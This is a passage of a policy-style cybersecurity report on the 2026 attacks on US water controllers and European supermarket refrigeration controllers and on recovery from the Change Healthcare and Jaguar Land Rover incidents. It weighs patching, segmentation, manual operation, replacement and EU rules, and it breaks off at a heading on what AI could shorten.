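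Execution control does not require the owner to know what the flaw is. Two days after the emergency fixes, PHP's developers warned of another way to run code on some unusually configured servers but did not issue an emergency fix. A month later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a further flaw that reopened the original route. An owner relying on patches had to react each time. A web server that can't open a shell or connect to unknown hosts has the same protection against all of these flaws, including those nobody has found.

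### Why so many machines go without

Evidence from these attacks suggests that many owners use few of these controls, even on machines that face the internet. Some ran PaperCut under an account that could control their whole network. The firewalls that Dream studied had their management pages open to outsiders. When the PHP details leaked, several well-run institutions switched their websites off because they saw no other safe option. They would have had less reason to do so if they had been confident that their servers could contain an intruder.

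One reason is that controls also disable legitimate features. In the hours before the PHP fix, people circulated two emergency settings. The first turned off the feature that reports upload progress, which few visitors would miss. The second refused every request in the format that websites use for uploads, which on many sites would stop customers from sending photographs or job applicants from attaching CVs. Owners could not be sure that the settings would work, because Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, said that upgrading was the only mitigation. Two days later, PHP itself advised turning off the same upload-progress feature until a fix arrived for the next flaw, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026).

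Any control that refuses actions by default has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Someone has to identify everything the software legitimately does, including the report that runs once a year, and approve it in advance. If they miss something, the control blocks it, the failure looks like a bug in the application, and the quickest fix is to turn the control off.

The other reason is staff time. A hospital might allow only approved programs to run on 1,000 office computers. Staff want to use new programs, and every update changes old ones, so requests for approval keep arriving. If the security team gets 40 requests a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, that is ten hours of work a day, more than one full-time job. Nobody notices when the control works, and the same team also has a queue of patches with deadlines.

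The balance is very different for a machine that does one job. A print server or a web server runs a handful of programs and talks to a few known addresses, and these change only when someone updates the server. The hospital could write outbound rules for its 20 most exposed servers in a few weeks and leave the 1,000 office computers for later. Hosting companies can do this for all their customers at once, as DreamHost did when it installed the PHP fix across its whole network, but a small organisation that runs its own server has to do the work itself.

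AI could take over much of the tedious part. A model can read a month of connection records, propose a list of permitted destinations and explain each entry for a person to approve. It can also test the proposed rules on a copy of the system before anyone switches them on. This is easier for AI than writing patches, because a mistake in a rule usually shows up quickly as a refused connection and the owner can reverse it in a minute. Some mistakes will take longer to appear, such as a rule that blocks a connection needed only for an annual report.

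## Water utilities and supermarket refrigeration in 2026: equipment that is rarely updated

In 2026, attackers interfered with water systems in at least 12 US states and with refrigeration in roughly 800 European supermarkets. In most cases they seem to have reached controllers that the owners had left open to the internet. A pump controller ought to be one of the easiest devices on a network to protect without a patch, because it does one job and exchanges data with only a few known machines.

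### Water systems in July

The attackers targeted water utilities' programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off according to a stored program. A PLC might start a pump when the level in a water tower drops. Many are at unstaffed sites, such as towers and sewer lift stations (which pump sewage uphill), and send data to operators through a cellular modem.

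On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert issued on 30 July, reported at least seven affected states. By early August, at least 12 states were affected, according to Forescout (2026), a security company that studies industrial equipment. Michigan had nine affected systems and South Dakota one lift station.

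The attackers targeted Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers. They connected over the internet, changed the controllers' network addresses, and turned on and set passwords, which locked the operators out. That they had to turn passwords on suggests some of the controllers had none. At least one organisation also noticed that the programs stored on controllers at several of its sites no longer matched, and found that somebody had altered them.

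The harm depended on whether a controller only monitored equipment or also ran it, and on whether staff could take over by hand. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Untreated groundwater can seep into pipes that lose pressure. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities told customers to boil their water.

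The effects differed between two Minnesota cities. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant. For a time the town had only the water in its tower, and it asked residents to use as little as possible for a few hours (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*). In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, the attack affected equipment at two water towers and 14 lift stations. Crews kept the system running until communications came back on Tuesday afternoon, and water levels and quality did not change.

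Minnesota's IT agency counted 30 water systems as affected because investigators confirmed malicious activity in their equipment, whether or not anyone's water supply suffered. The harm to residents was much less widespread than the intrusions.

### Who attacked the water systems

US officials suspect Iran, which has been at war with the United States since 28 February. SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026) relays a press report that investigators thought Iranian hackers were probably responsible. The intelligence agencies had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). On 20 August, Jones's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026) still described Iran-linked groups as suspects, and no formal public attribution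 seems to have followed.

It is reasonable to suspect Iranian hackers. Days before the attacks, CISA warned that Iranian hackers were exploiting PLCs exposed to the internet, and in 2016 the Justice Department charged Iranian hackers over an attack on a small dam near New York. But Forescout found no confirmed link between the campaign in CISA's warning and the July attacks, only similar methods and devices. Minnesota's investigators had not established that the same culprit was behind every incident, and the method was simple enough that many other groups could have used it.

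### The 2017 flaw

On 3 August Forescout searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 4,407 Rockwell controllers open to the internet, 2,844 of them in the United States. Twenty-two were in cities that the attackers had targeted, and 19 of those ran firmware with a flaw disclosed in 2017.

The evidence does not show that the attackers got in through a nine-year-old unpatched flaw. An attacker can use the flaw only if an optional service is on, and Forescout could not confirm that it was. Forescout also could not tell whether the 22 controllers had been attacked or whether they belonged to the utilities. Fifteen of the 22 were in one city, Eagan, with similar serial numbers and largely uniform firmware, so one owner's decision not to update may account for most of the 19 that were unpatched.

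Attackers could have caused the effects that utilities reported without exploiting a software flaw. Engineers configure these controllers through a protocol called EtherNet/IP, which, depending on the set-up, carries out commands without checking who sent them. A stranger can therefore operate an exposed controller that has no password, even if its software is fully updated. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Alec Davison of WaterISAC, an information-sharing group for the water sector, as saying that the attackers used unsophisticated tactics, often against controllers with weak or missing credentials.

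Sai Molige of Forescout judged that the scale and speed of the incidents fitted mass scanning better than a zero-day or custom malware, according to CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems*. But Braham said its attackers had used malware over a wireless connection, so the incidents may not all have worked the same way.

### Freezers in October and November

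Supermarket freezers regularly defrost by warming their cooling coils to melt built-up ice. In many stores, one central controller manages defrosting for all the units. The Danfoss controllers common in French supermarkets have a web page where staff can remotely monitor the equipment, adjust temperatures and review alarms (Doriane, 2026, *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure*).

On the night of 11 October, attackers used such controllers to force units across France into defrost. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) reported an initial count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. The finance minister later told parliament that the attack had hit roughly 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets. Some units reached 50°C, and several stores reported fires, according to *'Of extreme gravity'* (Canelakes,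 2026).

Danfoss said most of the affected controllers were either older models that no longer received security updates or newer ones running outdated firmware. The attack also reached other makes. Poireault (2026), in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, reported at least two affected supermarkets with Dixell controllers, and the US maker Copeland said attackers had also targeted some of its products.

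Flaws in this equipment had been public for months. In March 2025 Danfoss fixed one that let an attacker bypass the login, and by August 2025 it had fixed two more. Researchers at the security firm Claroty then showed that an attacker could combine two of the three to turn off the cooling while the controller kept reporting normal temperatures. They also found 23 flaws in a Copeland product, 21 of them severe, according to Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities*. In March 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) passed on a warning about versions of the Copeland software before 1.12.1.

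Nobody has publicly established which of these flaws the attackers used, if any. After the second wave, Danfoss said that the affected systems in the Netherlands were not on a secure network and still had their default passwords. If so, an attacker could have logged in with the passwords from the manual, without exploiting a flaw. On 20 November Danfoss disclosed another critical flaw, in its current controllers, but no authority has linked it to the attacks.

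The second wave hit at least 115 supermarkets in seven countries, by Canelakes' count, on the night of 1 November, again a Sunday. *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026) lists reports from nine countries, while Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire* puts the number at around a dozen. The Irish chain SuperValu cleared chilled and frozen food from 13 stores as a precaution. No group has claimed either wave. US military investigators are treating refrigeration failures at six or more military shops in late August as a suspected hack, but nobody has publicly linked them to the attacks in Europe.

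On the same night, attackers also changed the temperature settings of cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service to 110°C. Staff noticed and corrected the settings before any blood was lost. The attackers got in through an outside supplier's remote-monitoring software, so they could have succeeded even if the blood service had kept its own controllers off the internet.

### What owners did with three weeks' warning

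On 12 October CERT-FR, the French government's incident-response team, told operators to disconnect the Danfoss controllers or restrict access to them. Its *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026) also advises anyone who suspects a break-in to reset the controller to factory settings, install every available patch, change the passwords and set it up again.

The scanning company Censys tracked the response by counting the Danfoss control panels it could reach. The figures come from Poireault (2026), in *France*. The second row's date differs from the one in his article because only the dates below fit his worldwide total of 2,991 for 11 October.

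| Exposed Danfoss panels | 11 October | 14 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1,825 | 537 | −71% |
| Other countries | 1,166 | 966 | −17% |

French owners took their panels off the internet instead of patching them. The numbers of exposed panels on old, partly fixed and fully fixed versions all fell by about 70%, whereas patching would have raised the share on fixed versions. Censys thought disconnecting the panels was probably the best choice.

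Far fewer owners outside France disconnected their equipment in those first days, although the same warning and remedy applied to them. Three weeks later, the attackers targeted those countries. French supermarkets do not appear in reports of this second wave, which suggests that disconnecting worked, but the attackers may have just wanted new targets.

The response abroad was slow largely because the ability to act was divided between the supplier and its customers. Danfoss could write a patch for its newer controllers but could not install it in a customer's shop, and it had stopped supporting the older models. The owner of Intermarché said that Danfoss managed the affected systems and should be the one to file a criminal complaint. Danfoss pointed to the age of the equipment and the way customers had connected it. A store manager could unplug the network cable, but first had to know that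 the freezers had a web page.

Much of the work fell to the firms that install and maintain refrigeration. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) reports an interview with Stephan Moelans, who runs the Belgian installer Sabcobel. He said most of Sabcobel's customers had switched to a secure connection in the three weeks between the French attack and the second wave. On the night of the second wave, its technicians worked until morning to disconnect affected units. Moelans added that a thorough fix also needed physical changes to the units, which a software update cannot make.

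A spokesperson for the Swedish chain Ica said the attack reached only a small number of stores, those connected outside the chain's central network. A chain can protect all the stores on its central network with one change, but someone has to find the independently connected stores and fix them one by one.

### What the two cases say about AI

As reported, neither case required AI or a new flaw. Rockwell had been telling customers to keep its controllers off the internet since at least 2018, and someone with modest skills could have carried out the July attacks then. AI may still have helped. After the second wave, Amir Preminger of Claroty said that AI lets attackers scan networks quickly for weaknesses, though he was describing a general trend. The AI agents in the PaperCut campaign were discovered only because the attacker left working files in public, and no such files have surfaced in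 either case.

The cases therefore only partly support the claim that making flaws easier to find moves risk onto legacy systems. They are strong evidence that old equipment limits how well owners can defend themselves, but not that AI caused this, because the risk already existed. An attacker does not need a new flaw in a controller that accepts commands from anyone.

AI should matter more once owners close the easy route. Attackers will then have to get in through a contractor's remote access, a flaw in the cellular modem or the utility's office network, all of which take more work per victim. The PaperCut agents did that kind of work at hundreds of organisations in two days. AI could also help attackers understand the plant's program, which they need to do if they want to do more than lock operators out.

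Better flaw-finding also helps defenders less with this equipment than with current software. In Faghani's queue model, the repair rate is zero for a controller that its maker no longer supports, so every flaw found in it stays in the queue until the owner shields or removes the device.

### Why the equipment stays as it is

Equipment often stays in use long after its manufacturer stops supporting it. Danfoss phased out the AK-SC 355 in 2016 and declared the AK-SM 800 end-of-life in 2021, and both were among the models hit in 2026. Rockwell discontinued the MicroLogix 1100 in April 2022. More than four years later, Forescout found 349 of these controllers on the open internet, including 168 in the United States.

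Many owners do not install available patches. On 11 October, about 14 months after Danfoss had fixed all three flaws, 74% of exposed panels in France were still running older versions, as were 76% in Belgium, 80% in Romania and 81% in Poland. About a quarter of the French panels therefore had the fixes, a share that PHP servers seem to have reached in two weeks. The sample is biased, because owners who leave a control panel on the internet are probably careless about updates too. Controllers behind a firewall may be more up to date, but outside scans cannot detect them.

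Some owners are not free to update their equipment. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026), written for the network company Cisco, notes that medical and industrial systems are often certified only for a defined set of software. An owner who changes the software may lose the certificate. This kind of delay hurt Britain's health service in 2017, when the WannaCry malware spread through it and a significant minority of its systems still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had retired.

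Others could update but would have to send someone out. If updating each of Plymouth's 16 affected sites takes half a day, including the drive and a test, one technician needs eight working days for each round of updates. Operators will rarely think a flaw is worth that much work if it only matters when a stranger can reach the controller.

Small utilities tend to rely on contractors, some of whom leave default or weak passwords in place. The FBI and EPA found that third parties had provided similar network set-ups to several victims. An attacker who has worked out one customer's set-up can reuse the method on the contractor's other customers. Shared set-ups could also help defenders, because a contractor can make the same correction for every customer, as Sabcobel largely did.

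Funding and rules also differ by sector. Braham's mayor complained that states order towns to upgrade their utilities without paying for it. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require cybersecurity audits of water utilities, but it withdrew the requirement after three states and some industry groups sued. Water utilities therefore have no patching rule comparable to the electricity grid's.

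Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, also quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said that under half a percent of US water plants pay attention to cybersecurity, since about 420 of 151,000 belong to WaterISAC. This estimate is too low. Only about a third of those plants serve homes all year round, and counting only those raises the share to nearly 1%. A utility can also take security seriously without joining. Large utilities, which serve most people, are presumably more likely to be members. But even under generous assumptions, tens of thousands of small systems have nobody whose job is to read security alerts.

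In the affected cities, Forescout also found expired certificates, lapsed remote-access addresses, and a server that had displayed only a default Microsoft page since April 2019. It interprets these as signs that municipal utilities do not have a complete list of their equipment. Without one, they may leave forgotten controllers connected.

### Taking equipment off the internet

French shops cut their exposure by 71% in three days, but owners disconnect equipment very slowly when no attack prompts them. The number of Rockwell controllers on the internet fell from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026, or about 10% a year. At that pace, a 90% reduction would take about 23 years. A week after the July attacks, the count was 4,407, slightly above the June low, though scan results vary and may lag.

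Owners put these controllers online because operators can then check a lift station without driving there, and refrigeration engineers can often fix a fault remotely at night. An owner who disconnects a controller has to replace that access or do without it. Over 70% of the exposed US controllers connect through mobile carriers. For those, Forescout and the FBI recommend a private carrier network, which keeps the remote connection but gives outsiders no address to reach.

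Roughly 2,000 US controllers are on the networks of a few carriers. These carriers could possibly go further by blocking incoming connections to the configuration port by default and unblocking it for customers who ask. This would break remote access for some utilities that depend on it, but it would also protect owners who never read the alert, which no other available measure does.

An air gap, or complete disconnection, tends not to last. Lee describes how staff and contractors set up temporary links to move data or fix a fault, and the links then become semi-permanent. An owner who believes the gap exists may also stop checking for connections.

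### Filters and switches

Segmentation suits industrial equipment better than an office. A controller usually communicates with a few fixed machines, so Lee recommends a private network segment that only approved devices can reach. The list of approved devices rarely changes, unlike the hospital's list of permitted programs, but a town of 1,700 probably has to pay a contractor to write it.

Lee also recommends placing a firewall with intrusion prevention in front of the equipment. The firewall inspects incoming traffic and drops anything that matches a known attack, which is often called virtual patching. It can protect a device that will never get a patch, but only against flaws that someone has studied and written a rule for. An attack on a flaw that only the attacker's model has found gets through.

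Virtual patching would probably have done little against the July attacks. From what the FBI and EPA describe, the attackers sent ordinary configuration commands, which do not look like an exploit. A rule that accepts commands only from the utility's own engineering computers would have blocked them even if nobody recognised the attack. The firewall itself also needs patches, as the PHP attacks showed.

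Many PLCs have a simpler barrier, a key switch that blocks changes to the program, settings and firmware when set to "run". The FBI and EPA advise leaving it there except during updates. A physical switch has no code for an AI model to search, so it should remain effective as models improve. However, someone must visit the site for every legitimate change, and an operator who leaves the key in the remote position to avoid the trip loses the protection.

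None of these would have fully protected the blood service, where the supplier was supposed to have access. Its best remaining protection is to limit what even approved users can do. No cold room for blood should accept a setting of 110°C. The controller's software could reject the command, and a separate thermostat could cut the heating if the software is also compromised. Moelans may have meant something like this when he said that refrigeration units need physical modification.

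### Replacement

The FBI and EPA tell utilities to keep a rolling 12-month list of equipment that is about to lose support, and to replace or isolate each item by a fixed date. A small town will usually isolate equipment first because replacing it is expensive. Suppose a new controller costs $10,000, including an engineer's time to move the program over and test it. A town of 1,700 people with eight controllers would pay $80,000, or $47 per resident, while a city of 80,000 with 40 controllers would pay $5 per resident.

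A new controller can also be vulnerable if it is connected to the internet. In November, Danfoss disclosed a critical flaw in the product line it still supports, before a fix was available. The flaw lets an attacker corrupt the controller's memory without logging in. An owner who had replaced an AK-SM 800 with a current model after the October attack and connected the new one to the internet would have been exposed. Replacement does give owners access to patches again, which mainly helps those who will install them.

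### Running by hand

Manual operation limited the damage in July better than any security product did. It works when the physical process has some slack, such as stored water. If Braham's residents each use 400 litres a day, a full tower with a hypothetical capacity of 600,000 litres would last about 21 hours, or 42 if they halve their use, and the town needed only a few hours.

Manual operation also requires more staff. If someone had to check each of Plymouth's 14 lift stations every eight hours, and each visit took 40 minutes including driving, the 42 daily visits would take 28 hours of work, or more than three extra staff. A city can find them for two days, but Davison said that the attacks had forced some utilities into sustained manual operation, which is much harder to staff. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise running by hand, since experienced operators retire and their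 successors may have run the system only from a screen.

A supermarket has much less time to respond to an attack on its freezers than a utility with a water tower has. Food in a unit that is being heated spoils within hours, and the shop may be empty on a Sunday night. Staff can switch to manual control only if they know something is wrong, and in Claroty's demonstration a controller reported normal temperatures with the cooling off. In July, CISA described Iranian hackers who had altered PLC programs so that a system could become unsafe without alerting its operators. A cheap thermometer that is not connected to the controller would expose false temperature readings, and a separate pressure gauge or level sensor would reveal a hidden problem at a water plant.

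Staff cannot run a machine by hand if the attacker has broken it. Cooling Post, a trade publication, reported that an Iranian-sponsored attack on an Israeli food processor reprogrammed the refrigeration controllers and destroyed the compressors. The company then had to repair or replace its equipment before it could cool anything, which takes far longer than resetting a password.

### Could AI repair old code?

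Makers usually stop supporting a product because maintaining it costs more than it earns. AI has made patches cheaper to write, so a maker could now afford to fix at least the worst flaws in models it has retired. That would help owners of the AK-SC 355, who had no patch.

Patches take longer to test on the real hardware and install than to write. Danfoss had already written patches for the AK-SM 800A, but about three quarters of the exposed French panels lacked them. Errors are also more dangerous here. Automatic checks missed many wrong patches in Team Atlanta's experiment, and a wrong patch in a pump controller can flood a street. An owner who lets an AI rewrite the firmware without the maker's help would probably also lose any certification and remaining support. There seem to be no public trials of AI-written patches on working industrial controllers.

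AI is more promising for helping engineers replace and monitor the old controllers. A model could translate a MicroLogix 1100's program for a newer controller, which would cut the engineering cost of replacement, and an engineer could run both versions side by side on a bench before switching over. A model could also compare the program running on each controller with a saved copy, which is how one victim discovered the July tampering. Mistakes in that comparison would do little harm because they would only cause false alarms.

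### What the EU will require of makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital components, requires makers to fix vulnerabilities in products sold from 11 December 2027. They must do so throughout a support period that reflects how long customers can be expected to use the product, and that lasts at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Security updates must normally be free, and each must stay available for at least ten years after its release. Makers must tell buyers at the time of purchase the month and year in which support ends. Products must come with secure default settings. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

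One duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, even if it sold the product years ago. The French attack came a month later, so if the attackers used a flaw in Danfoss's or Copeland's software, this rule should alert other countries faster than news reports do.

The support duty will take much longer to have an effect. It does not cover equipment sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it, so a controller installed in the summer of 2027 could run for 20 years without ever being covered. A maker might also argue for a support period close to the five-year minimum, although that would be hard to justify for a refrigeration controller, since shops were still using a model retired in 2016.

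The act does not require shops or utilities to install the updates that makers provide. Owners of the AK-SM 800A already had patches and did not install them, so for owners like these the rule on default settings may help more than the years of extra support. A controller that will not start until someone sets a password is safer from the first day, even if nobody ever updates it.

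## Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover: how long recovery takes

Many of the water utilities attacked in July could run their pumps by hand while they reset their controllers. A company whose main work is moving data cannot do that work by hand, so the harm lasts until it has restored systems it can trust and resumed normal service. Change Healthcare, which passes medical bills between American hospitals and insurers, needed two weeks to get pharmacies working again and nine months to restore its main billing platform. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) built no cars in Britain for about five weeks.

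No public evidence ties either attack to AI or to a newly found software flaw. But a victim has to make much the same repairs whether the intruder used an AI-written exploit or a stolen password.

### Nine days inside Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare is the largest medical claims clearinghouse in the United States, and about 189,000 medical providers use it, according to the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (2024). The health insurer UnitedHealth Group owns it.

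On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that gave staff remote access to their work computers. The portal did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that the intruders then moved through Change's systems and copied data for nine days (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). On 21 February they ran ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner cannot open them.

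UnitedHealth did not yet know how the attackers had got in, so it immediately cut Change off from everything else. Witty says the attack never spread beyond Change. Disconnecting Change also stopped a large part of the country's medical billing.

Change had not isolated its backup systems from its main ones, and the ransomware locked both. Witty told Congress that this was the main reason recovery took so long, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The parts that Change ran in the cloud came back quickly, but the older data centres, where some of the technology dated back 40 years, took longer.

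UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, which Witty said was to protect patients' data (Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*). It still had to replace thousands of laptops, change login credentials, rebuild the data centre network and add servers. Witty said its teams had "literally built this platform back from scratch" so that customers could be sure nothing of the attacked system remained (Physicians Practice, 2024).

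### When each service came back

The dates below come from Witty's testimony, from UnitedHealth Group's *Information on the Change Healthcare Cyber Response* and, for the last row, from KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024).

| Service | Back in 2024 | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic payments to providers | week of 4 March | 2 weeks |
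| Pharmacy claims, at 99% of pharmacies | 7 March | 15 days |
| Main tools for submitting claims | week of 25 March | 5 weeks |
| Checks on patients' insurance cover | 3 April | 6 weeks |
| Further checking and routing of claims | week of 25 April | 9 weeks |
| Clearinghouse platform | November | 9 months |

UnitedHealth restored pharmacy services first because patients needed their medicines. It restored the oldest systems last, Witty told a House committee (Healthcare Finance News). Some functions were still unavailable in November, by which time the attack had cost about $2 billion (TechRadar's *Huge US healthcare payment network finally restored after ransomware attack*).

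Most of these dates are when UnitedHealth called a service restored, and customers came back more slowly. The table lists electronic payments under the week of 4 March, but SC Media reported that they were due to start returning on 15 March, and on 1 May Witty said payment volume was at 86% of its previous level. Some of the missing 14% may never have returned, because UnitedHealth sent work to competitors during the outage.

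### What hospitals lost

By mid-March, the value of claims that hospitals and doctors sent to insurers had dropped to 63% of the expected level, according to Kodiak Solutions, a billing-data company whose records cover more than 1,850 hospitals (SecurityInfoWatch's *Kodiak* (2024)). The Office of Financial Research cites separate data in which hospitals' revenue for the first quarter of 2024 was 16.5% to 17.9% below projections. The attack affected only the last 40 days of that quarter, so if the whole shortfall came in those days, revenue was nearly 40% below projections during them. That is close to the 37% drop in claims, but payments normally arrive some weeks after claims, so part of the match may be luck.

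In the same weeks the American Hospital Association surveyed US hospitals, and nearly 1,000 replied. Of those, 94% reported financial harm, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, and nearly 40% said patients had trouble getting care because insurers were slow to approve it (*Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances*, 2024). These figures may overstate the harm, because the association lobbies for hospitals, which were then asking for relief, and the worst-hit hospitals had the most reason to answer.

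Much of the money eventually arrived. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*, revenue from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, fell sharply until the end of March among 476 hospitals that received emergency federal funding. It then rose above the previous year's level in April and May. But a late payment can still close a small practice that needs the money to pay its staff. Large hospitals typically hold enough cash to cover four to ten months of costs, while 55% of doctors in a survey by the American Medical Association had used their own money to cover their practice's expenses. At the end of June, the smallest providers were still missing about 7% of their expected Medicare revenue from the first quarter.

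Emergency money often did not reach the hospitals that needed it. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) describes research on nearly 4,400 hospitals, of which only 11% applied for and received federal advances. Those hospitals' Medicare revenue had fallen by an average of 66% over six weeks, but most received advances larger than their losses. More than 300 hospitals with losses as bad or worse received no advance, and these were more often rural and independent.

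In the American Hospital Association's survey, 67% of hospitals called switching clearinghouses difficult or very difficult. Change had exclusive contracts with more than a third of its clients, and some insurers accepted claims only through Change, so even hospitals that used a competitor could not send claims to those insurers. Change waived the exclusivity after the attack, but each switch still took time and money.

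### Five weeks without cars

In the first of a series of notices titled *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), JLR said on 2 September that it had shut down its own systems to limit the damage. On 23 September it extended the production stop to 1 October. By 25 September it had restored enough computing capacity to start clearing overdue payments to suppliers, and its parts warehouse was returning to full operation (JLR). Limited production restarted on 8 October.

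The company had good reason to restore supplier payments before car production. It has nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands more behind them, and many had cut pay, sent staff home to make up the hours later, or laid people off. At least one owner took out a personally backed loan to keep the business going. On 19 September the industry's trade body brought suppliers and government officials together so that the officials could hear this directly (SystemTek's *Joint statement on UK government-industry supplier meeting* (2025)).

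The government then guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR through its export credit agency. Under this scheme, the government covers most of the loan if the borrower fails to repay, which makes lenders more willing to lend (teiss). The loan was meant to support JLR's suppliers (Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*), but it went to JLR, so it helped a small parts maker only if JLR passed the money on quickly.

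In June 2026 the New York Times, relying on people close to the investigation, reported that Russian hackers were responsible for the attack on JLR. Specialists quoted by Muncaster (2026), in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*, find this plausible partly because nobody seems to have demanded a ransom. Ashish Shrestha, JLR's security chief at the time, would not confirm who did it, but he said the attackers told him within a day not to involve the police, which sounds more like extortion. If there was no ransom demand, JLR could not have tried to buy a decryption key and could recover only by rebuilding.

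### The £1.9 billion estimate

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that grades the severity of cyber incidents from one to five, estimated that the JLR incident cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations and graded the incident a three. It had no access to JLR's internal financial records, so it relied on published accounts, sales volumes, supplier data, industry benchmarks and conversations with people in the industry, some of them anecdotal. The estimate excludes losses abroad.

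Lost output is the largest part of the model. While production was stopped, JLR built almost 5,000 fewer cars a week in Britain, which the Centre estimated cost £108 million a week in fixed costs and lost profit. Five weeks at that rate cost £540 million. The Centre then assumed that output rose in a straight line from 8 October to full production in early January, almost 13 weeks. On average, half of normal output is missing over that period, which costs about another £690 million, more than the complete stop.

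The Centre chose the January date in October, before anyone could know when output would return to normal. If it had done so by mid-November instead, the slow return would have cost only about £300 million. Analysts quoted by Reuters gave a lower estimate of losses, around £50 million a week, perhaps because they did not count fixed costs. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official quoted by Muncaster, puts the cost to JLR itself at about $350 million (some £270 million) for the financial year, which may leave out profit on cars it never built. The £1.9 billion estimate seems to be the right order of magnitude, but the exact figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

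### The five steps of a recovery

A company that has lost control of its network has to do roughly the same things in roughly the same order.

| Step | The work | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Disconnect systems so that the intruder can go no further | A decision by a few people |
| Decide what to trust | Find out where the intruder has been | Skilled investigators, and trust |
| Rebuild the accounts | Give every user a login the intruder does not know | People |
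| Restore the data | Copy clean backups onto clean machines | Hardware and computing speed |
| Reconnect partners | Persuade customers and suppliers to link up again | Trust, and staff at other organisations |

Containment takes minutes or hours, but it starts the outage. Both companies disconnected systems that might still have worked because they could not tell which ones were safe. A company with a well-segmented network can shut down fewer systems.

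Deciding what to trust is harder. In the CrowdStrike outage, technicians had to repair machines by hand, but they knew exactly which file was at fault. After a break-in, nobody has a list of what the attackers changed. JLR may have had two intruders, since the New York Times reported that a Jordanian hacker had got into part of the network independently of the Russians. Removing every trace of one would then have left the other inside. Shrestha said his team took its time so that the attackers could not strike again. Hale (2026), in *Businesses are putting themselves at risk of cyberattacks — by recovering too fast*, relays a general warning against rushing. Change avoided part of this problem by rebuilding. Rebuilding takes more work than investigating, but the amount is more predictable, and investigators may never fully determine what is safe to keep.

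The directory of accounts comes next, because an intruder who controls it can create new logins at will. After the attack, Shrestha made more than 30,000 employees reset their passwords in person (Palmer (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*). A reset by email takes seconds, but an intruder who can read the email also learns the new password. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check one person's identity and set a password, 30,000 people need 5,000 hours. With 50 desks open eight hours a day, that takes 12.5 working days, and faster computers would not shorten it.

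Copying data back is the only step whose speed depends mostly on machines. Moving 500 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half days at full speed, and a second connection halves the time. This requires a clean backup, which Change did not have.

The order in which systems return matters as well as the speed. *When all computers shut down*, a study of a teaching hospital that lost every computer system to an attack, found that births, heart catheterisations and outpatient visits continued at their usual level while surgery and emergency visits fell sharply. Clinical activity began to recover in the second week. It rose by 30% when the medical records and laboratory system returned and by 50% when the imaging archive did. For hospitals in general, a study summarised by Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare organisations, found that patient numbers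 fell 17% to 24% in the first week and took about three weeks to recover.

Reconnecting partners depends on people the victim does not employ. Unlimited Systems' *EDI Services Restoration Update* (2024), a notice from a billing-software company to its clients, describes how the company set up new routes for claims, payment notices and insurance checks one after another, with new programming and testing for each. Its clients' offices had to work around the gaps until late April. UnitedHealth offered customers third-party security documents. Even reconnected hospitals had months of work left. The American Hospital Association expected insurers to refuse many of their late claims (Healthcare IT News' *UHG says it's rebuilding Change Healthcare with cloud-based security*).

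### What AI could shorten

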